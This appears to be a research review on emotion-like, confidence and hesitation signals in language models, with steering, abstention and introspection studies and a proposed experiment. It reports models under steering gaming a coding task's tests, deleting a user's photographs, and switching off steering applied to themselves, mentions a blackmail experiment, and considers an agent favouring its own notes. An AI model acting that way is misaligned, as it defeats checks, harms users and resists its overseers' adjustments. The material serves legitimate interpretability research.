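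Steering with the good-news direction made at least 92% of neutral prompts more positive in each model. The bad-news direction had weak effects in the Qwen models and a reversed effect in Llama.

Even if the early peak is real, it isn't a low road like the one LeDoux proposed for the amygdala. In these models, every token goes through all the layers before the model produces the next one. A signal in the fifth layer therefore can't produce a response before the later layers finish, whereas a quick signal in the brain might make a person jump before slower processing is done.

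### Choosing by a hidden signal

In most of these experiments, steering could change the model's words, and the model might then have reacted to what it had written. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to exclude this. They used the fact that a language model saves intermediate results for every token it processes and draws on them later. Two conversations can therefore contain exactly the same words but have different saved results. The experiment had three steps:

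1. Without steering, a model wrote six short descriptions of each of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".
2. The researchers had the model process this text again, and added a positive or negative valence vector only during the passages about one of the zones.
3. They switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

The text contained no sign of the intervention, but positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other. Stronger steering had larger effects. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid.

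Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects than valence. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow also had smaller effects. The main effect was robust in five of the seven open models tested. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B, where valence mattered only for the question about avoiding, and Gemma-3-27B, where the effect shrank at the largest doses.

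The model seems to have attached the valence to the place rather than storing it as its own experience, much as V(bend) attaches danger to the bend without recording who was bitten or why. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the descriptions so that a woman called Maya visited the zones. Steering her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering the model's own visits. It also changed the model's predictions of what a man named Sam would choose, although he had never been to either zone.

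In OLMo-2-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, this behaviour was nearly absent after pretraining. It emerged mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The valence direction hardly changed. The model apparently learned to represent good and bad during pretraining, and training on preferences connected that representation to its choices.

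Berg and Kaiser also gave this model a tool that cleared whatever "adjustment" was active, without explaining what the adjustment did. The model used the tool in about 35% of rounds under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, 7% under random steering and 4–5% under positive steering. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than an unsteered model did. In one conversation, it removed the negative steering and wrote in the same turn that it had no personal experiences.

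This looks like escape from something unpleasant, but it is weaker evidence than the zone experiment. Here the steering could affect the model's text, so the model may have responded to its own gloomy words. The vector also came from passages about situations, such as an overflowing inbox or a burning sauce, that people in such passages usually want to end.

### What the researchers claim about feeling

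None of these researchers claims to have shown that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and depend on these internal representations. They point out that the model has no heartbeat or hormones, which for William James would rule out emotion, and that the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. A novelist who describes a character's terror also represents an emotion without necessarily feeling it.

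Berg and Kaiser doubt that any behavioural result could establish that a model has experiences. However, they argue that explaining a model's avoidance of negative states by its training doesn't count against the model having a stake in them, since learning through reward explains the same avoidance in animals. That seems right, but their experiment with Maya makes it hard to say whose stake it would be.

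### Whether the vectors are shortcuts

The best evidence that these signals act early comes from the token just before the assistant's reply. Across eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the vectors' activity at that token and their average activity over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The correlation was 0.59 for the punctuation at the end of the user's message. Something like an emotional tone therefore exists before the first word of the reply. This resembles an evaluation that acts before deliberation, but eight prompts are few, and the signal could equally be part of a plan for the reply that the model has already computed.

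The cheating experiments fit better with an evaluation that determines what deliberation focuses on. When the model was steered toward desperation on the list-of-numbers task, it still reasoned in an orderly way, but it turned to finding a weakness in the tests, while an unsteered run concluded that the time limit was unrealistic. But the steering was on throughout, so the experiment can't show that the vector narrowed the options at the start rather than affecting every step a little.

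The model's choice between Berg and Kaiser's zones comes closest to an evaluation that replaces deliberation, since the model chose according to a stored signal with no reasons available. But it had nothing to deliberate about, because the zones were meaningless and choosing one over the other had no consequences.

None of these results shows that the vectors save computation, which is the central claim in the case for emotion as a shortcut. The model does the same amount of work for each token whichever vectors are active, so any saving would have to come from reaching an equally good decision in fewer tokens. The desperate run instead used additional tokens to examine the test lists and write more code after the standard method had failed. Although the cheating solution was a shortcut through the task, the signal behind it didn't necessarily reduce the model's reasoning.

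The purpose of such a shortcut is also unclear. The walker's fear protects her, whereas the "desperate" vector led the model to write code that its user wouldn't want, with no obvious benefit to the model. A simpler explanation is that the model continues a pattern in human writing, where desperate people cut corners. It could still be using a shortcut, because a compact summary of how desperate people behave could be an efficient way to predict what they do next. That shortcut would save effort in predicting text rather than help an agent look after itself.

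Activity along a vector may fade when the passage ends, but Berg and Kaiser showed that a trace in the saved results can still affect a choice several turns later, so the vectors' local scope is a weaker objection than it first appears. They tested the effect only for choices about the same zones, so it isn't known whether it carries over to an unrelated task, as a person's mood can.

An experiment could directly test whether valence reduces the reasoning a model needs. Researchers would give a model decisions with real consequences and limit how many tokens of reasoning it could use. They would then remove the valence directions from its activity and compare the results with those of removing random directions. If valence works as a shortcut, removing it should harm decisions most when the model can use few reasoning tokens, and allowing more reasoning should reverse much of the harm.

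## Whether current AI systems hesitate

The blackmail experiment with the "nervous" vector didn't measure hesitation. Other researchers have studied it more directly, though they use the word for quite different behaviours. A language model may write "wait" in the middle of its reasoning, or decline to answer a question. A robot arm may slow down and waver on its way to an object. These behaviours are hesitation only if conflict or uncertainty inside the system causes them. Hesitation like the frightened diver's should also concern the system itself and grow when more is at stake.

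### The word "wait"

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They often break off with "wait" or "hmm" and go back over a step, which looks like doubt.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what produces these words in one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers made it by training an ordinary maths model on a larger model's reasoning. Hu and colleagues built a close copy in which they could isolate most of what this training had added, divided into about 229,000 "features" that are each active only in certain contexts. For example, one might respond to a branch of mathematics, while another makes the word "Wait" more likely.

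In one run, the copy correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 21 + 49 = 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction and found that the largest contributions came from features that promote hesitation words. These drew on features that respond only to the formatting around the prompt, which is the same for every problem. The answer, 70, contributed almost nothing, and no feature in the trace checked the answer or expressed uncertainty.

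Hu and colleagues then removed all the features of these two kinds, 2.4% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens, and responses became less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competition problems to which the model gives its longest answers, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. When they suppressed the features in the original model instead of the copy, accuracy fell slightly.

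Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably removed the word, but the model usually did just as well without it. If "wait" regularly marked a mistake that the model was about to correct, removing it should have left more mistakes uncorrected. That may have happened on the hardest problems, but on the others the model seems to have been rechecking work that it was not going to improve.

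However, the trace shows only what the extra training added. If the original maths model already had some signal of uncertainty, the new features could draw on it without the signal appearing as a feature. The study shows that this model can write "wait" without any detectable uncertainty about its answer, but it doesn't show that the model is never uncertain.

Models mostly learn to write "wait" by copying it from examples. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, followed the word through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers took a model that didn't use "wait" and trained it only by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy in mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 models began to use the word with any frequency. Another 14 models that didn't use the word were trained on written examples of reasoning instead, and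 13 of them picked it up.

A copied word can still come to mean something. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving a model the beginning of a correct solution, or the same beginning with one arithmetic error inserted, and recording whether a word such as "wait" followed within two sentences. They scored the results with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

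c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often the word follows an error, the false-alarm rate is how often it follows correct work, and z converts a rate into standard deviations from 50%. A higher d′ means the word better distinguishes errors from correct work, and a lower c means the model uses it more readily. If a model writes "wait" after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps, its d′ is about 1.1 and its c is about 0.3. If further training raises these rates to 80% and 30%, d′ rises to about 1.4 and c falls to about −0.2. Kou and colleagues found a change of this kind in OLMo-3, which already used "wait" before its developers began rewarding correct answers.

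Other studies give mixed evidence. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "wait" often appears near a sudden jump in a model's probability for an answer. It tends to introduce a new line of thought before the jump and a double-check after it. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that words like "wait" were about equally common before and after the point where a model commits to an answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), "wait" was the most common sign of uncertainty, with a frequency of 73%. That figure measures how often "wait" appears where a model expresses uncertainty, not how often a model is uncertain when it writes "wait".

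Engineers can use the word "wait" as a warning without settling what it means. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) let a small model do most of the reasoning and call in a larger one when hesitation words appear in several steps in a row. They also found that the small model was often highly confident when it was wrong, so the absence of these words doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is correct. In about 95% of its clearly incorrect steps, the small model gave nearly every token a probability of more than 95%, compared with 38% of steps overall.

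None of these experiments varied how much a mistake would matter, so they can't show whether models write "wait" more often when the stakes are higher. When something does prompt the word, it seems to be an error in the text, which a model could respond to without any representation of itself.

### Declining to answer

There is much better evidence that an internal state causes models to withhold answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, studied GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, and proceeded in four phases:

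1. Each model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, adjusted so that it matched the model's actual accuracy. In a separate step, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be correct.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers raised or lowered confidence inside Gemma by steering, and counted how often it abstained.
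4. They told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence in the first phase was a far better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

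For the third phase, the researchers made a steering vector by subtracting Gemma's activity on low-confidence questions from its activity on high-confidence ones. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with strong steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with strong steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was about five percentage points lower under strong high-confidence steering than under strong low-confidence steering.

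So the steered direction affects abstention. It is less clear that it represents confidence, because "high confidence" in this phase meant that the model strongly preferred its best answer *to abstaining*. The direction might therefore include a simple tendency to pick or avoid the "abstain" option. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model used its confidence. But they counted the probability of choosing "abstain" as part of the shift in confidence, and the model abstains exactly when that probability is the highest, so confidence was almost certain to account for a large share of the effect.

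The last phase showed that models can adjust their standard when someone tells them to, though not exactly. GPT-4o's behaviour roughly followed this rule:

stated threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%. If the instructions set the threshold at 60%, GPT-4o should answer when it is 80% confident, but it would usually abstain. The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. The first version had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

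The models' stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures were only modestly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). Yet in all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers had accounted for the probabilities. When deciding whether to abstain, a model therefore seems to use some assessment of its answer beyond how strongly it favours that answer. This is the best evidence so far that a language model monitors its own confidence, which is one of the modest degrees of self-reference. Kumaran and colleagues note that their results are consistent with this interpretation but do not prove it.

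### Where the confidence comes from

*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up, examined what the models' confidence measures. A model gives every possible answer a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. With two possible answers, the gap between the scores might reflect the strength of the evidence, as the running total does in the drift-diffusion model, or it might reflect only a looser preference that tends to be right.

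Mistakes on easy problems help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model has to say which of two patches has the higher contrast, and the difference is large. It will get this wrong only if irrelevant details of the picture mislead it, and these will rarely outweigh the evidence by much. If the gap reflects evidence, it should therefore be smaller for wrong answers to easy problems than for wrong answers to hard ones. For right answers, the gap should instead be larger on easier problems.

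Both patterns appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B when it compared contrasts, sizes and shapes, and when it judged which of two cities had more people. They also appeared in nearly all the tests of three other models. With blurred pictures of more complicated scenes, the gap still helped predict which answers were right, but it no longer shrank for wrong answers to easier questions. The researchers point out that nobody knows how evidence should accumulate in those tasks, so the result is hard to interpret.

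They also told Qwen to withdraw an answer to the contrast task unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were correct. The paper calls this near-optimal, which is fair as a description of how well Qwen ranked its answers. But Qwen set its standard much too high. Of the answers it withdrew, 91.2% were also correct, so a model that applied the 60% rule properly would have kept most of them.

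Most of these models gave their answer or their "abstain" as a single digit, with no delay before it, so in one respect abstaining isn't hesitation. It resembles the dolphin's use of its third paddle more than its wavering between the other two.

### Penalties that models ignore

If abstention were like human caution, a model would abstain more when errors carried larger penalties. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses 100 points, that threshold rises to about 99%.

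*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models of the time almost never abstained, even as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100. Researchers told the models the penalty, let them abstain and asked them to maximise their score. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini was much more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same amount made almost no difference, which is correct because the best choice stays the same.

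The evidence reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) is mixed. In one set of tests, leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. They made better choices when the problem was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In another test, telling models to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty.

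This fits with what GPT-4o did when it was given a threshold. Models seem to have a usable confidence signal and can compare it with a threshold they are given, but they often fail to work out the threshold from the stakes. A person who learns that a wrong answer will cost her £100 instead of £1 doesn't usually need to be told to be more careful. But she would lose her own money, while these penalties were only numbers in the instructions and had no consequence for the model.

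### Robots that look undecided

A robot can look hesitant without any uncertainty in its control system. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) had dancers guide a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The arm's starting position and the tower's location were always the same. The recordings contain pauses and retreats that a robot could later replay, but the arm had no decision to make while the dancers moved it.

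In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) built such movements from approaching, pausing, retreating, probing and twitching. They define hesitance as wavering between approach and withdrawal, much like Miller's rat, and fear as retreating while keeping watch. For every movement, people who watched videos of the arm chose the intended state more often than any other. The study was meant to test whether viewers could recognise the display, and they could. The results don't show whether there was any conflict inside the robot, because the researchers had specified the movements in advance.

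Designers can tie a robot's display of hesitation to its actual uncertainty. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues describe earlier work by Hough and Schlangen, in which people judged a robot's uncertainty more reliably when its movements were designed to express it. Such a display is useful, but like the screen that displayed "fear=0.8", it can sometimes be removed without changing the robot's decisions. An engineer could test for this by resolving the robot's uncertainty while leaving its movement program unchanged. If the robot still wavers, uncertainty isn't causing the wavering. She could also increase the penalty for a collision and see whether the arm becomes more cautious without any change to the program.

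### Prompts that turn a model on itself

Asking a system whether it feels undecided might seem easier. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tested whether self-reference changes what models report about their experience. They told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. After each model responded, they asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience". Another language model judged whether the reply described a subjective experience.

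In the three control conditions, the model wrote about the history of the Roman Empire in a similarly continuous way, generated ideas about consciousness, or received only the final question. Each model had 50 trials in every condition.

| Model | Question only | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Attend to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
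| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |

The effect is close to the maximum possible in every model except Claude 4 Opus. The controls show that neither a long task nor the topic of consciousness is enough to produce it. But the main prompt also includes instructions to stay in the present and avoid "third-person explanations", which the other two writing tasks lack. After writing several paragraphs of present-tense contemplation, a model may simply continue in the same voice. A better control would use an equally intimate present-tense writing task about something else, such as a candle flame.

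Berg and colleagues tried to rule out role play by steering Llama 3.3 70B. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed features related to deception and role play, but in only 16% when they strengthened those features. They suggest that the model may be playing a role when it *denies* having experiences. But they concede that a model could draw on human self-description without representing this as pretence, and these features would not detect that.

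Later work gives more reason for caution. Comşa and Shanahan argue that a report is introspective only if the state it describes helped to cause it. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) points out that experiments that rely on prompts alone don't try to meet this condition. It measured whether models give the same answer each time and reports that the self-referential prompts made answers less stable. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), whose title states its result, included one of the exercises from the 2025 study.

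One of Berg and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing for hesitation. They gave models paradoxes, such as a request to prove that 1 + 1 = 3 while admitting that it is false, and asked about any sense of internal conflict. Models that had first been prompted to focus on themselves wrote replies that a judge scored as more self-aware. But the experiment didn't measure whether the models took longer, changed course or became more cautious, so the result is only about how models write about conflict.

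### Whether models can detect their own states

A stronger test creates a known state inside the model and asks the model about it. Lindsey added vectors for particular concepts to the activity of Claude models. The models sometimes detected something unusual and occasionally named the concept. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), they made no false claims in 100 trials without an added vector. The paper also describes two problems that later researchers found with such tests. Adding a vector can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and a model may detect something odd without being able to tell whether it is in its own activity or in the text it received.

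Researchers also helped models produce some of the impressive results. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), two models often named the injected word, but they only had to complete a sentence that the researchers had started for them, which already included the claim to have detected a thought.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, avoided these problems with stricter controls. He took a direction that other researchers had linked to pain, added it to three open models as they did ordinary tasks, and asked them whether anything had changed. He also had the models read their altered answers without the direction, to test whether the text alone revealed the change. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never identified the added state correctly unless they could also do so from the text alone.

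The state was nevertheless present in the models' activity, where a simple classifier could distinguish "pain" from "sadness" with at least 98% accuracy. It also affected their behavior. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and in 16–29% under the sadness direction. After a little extra training, the smaller models could report the state perfectly on new tasks, so the information had already been available to them.

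The label "pain" may not fit this direction. When Ferrara let the models complete "I feel:" with the direction applied, they wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never a word for physical pain. However, a poor label can't explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B said every time that nothing had changed.

These results limit what researchers can learn by asking a model "Are you hesitating?" It may deny a state that is changing its behaviour, or a different prompt may lead it to describe an experience that nobody has found in it. Its reports can still be informative, since stated confidence helped predict abstention, but researchers have reason to place some trust in that measure only because they checked it against what the model did.

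### The problem of imitation

Language models learn to continue text written by people, including many expressions of doubt and second thoughts. A model would therefore produce a hesitant person's words in suitable places whether or not it had a similar state. Suppose a model is unsure in half of all passages, and writes "wait" in 90% of those and in 80% of the passages where it is sure. Because the word would probably have appeared anyway, seeing it should raise a reader's estimate that the model is unsure only from 50% to 53%.

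People also learn to say "wait" from others, so a model that learned the word by imitation could still be hesitating when it uses it. But evidence of hesitation has to come from something the model couldn't easily learn from human text. No book records which facts GPT-4o is unsure of, so copying people can't fully explain why it abstains on questions about them. Steering also helps because it changes the model's state without changing the text of the question.

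### An experiment that could separate the causes

No study described here varied stakes, uncertainty and self-relevance separately in the same task. An experiment could do so with an agent that runs a small computer system and has to delete one of two folders. One is a spare copy and the other is the only copy of some working notes. Before deleting either, the agent can inspect the folders further or pass the decision to a person.

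Researchers would independently vary the evidence about which folder is the spare (weak or strong), the points lost by deleting the wrong one (10 or 100), and who owns the notes. The notes would be either the agent's own, which it needs for its later tasks, or another agent's, which that agent needs for the same number of tasks. Ownership would not change the number of points lost. To reduce the influence of human stories, researchers would have the agent learn which notes were its own by using them, and would never mention memory, survival or harm in the instructions.

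The main measure would be how many inspections the agent made before deciding. Researchers would also record reversals and requests for help, and count words like "wait" separately. Suppose that inspection raises the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 90% when the evidence is weak, and from 90% to 97% when it is strong. The value of inspecting is the reduction in the expected loss:

| | Wrong choice loses 10 | Wrong choice loses 100 |
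|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 3 | 30 |
| Strong evidence | 0.7 | 7 |

If an inspection deducts 2 points, an agent that cares only about points should inspect in every case except the one worth 0.7, and ownership should not affect its choice. The researchers should add a condition in which the agent has already seen everything. The frightened diver hesitates even though she has nothing left to find out, but an agent that only calculates should not hesitate in that condition.

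| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Wait" becomes more common, but inspections don't | The words are a display and the agent isn't hesitating |
| Inspections depend only on the evidence | Confidence drives the pause, and the standard for acting is fixed |
| They depend on evidence and stakes, roughly as in the table above | Sensible caution, which doesn't require emotion |
| They also increase when the notes are the agent's own | The agent gives its own losses extra weight |
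| High stakes delay the agent even when inspection can reveal nothing | Something closer to dread than to calculation |

The last two results could still be imitation, since fictional machines often protect their own memories. To check, researchers could tell a new agent that some notes were its own but give it no use for them. If it guarded them just as carefully, it would be responding to the label. They could also raise the agent's confidence by steering, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma. That should shorten a pause caused by doubt about the folders, but might not shorten one caused by the size of the loss.

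The remaining test is whether caution carries over to an unrelated task, such as sorting photographs. A language model's activity depends on the text it has processed, so a tense first task could make it cautious later just because of that text. To rule this out, researchers could adapt Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment. The model would process the same record of the first task with and without steering towards low confidence, then sort the photographs with the steering off. If it checked the photographs more carefully after the steered run, the extra caution would have come from a state not contained in the text.
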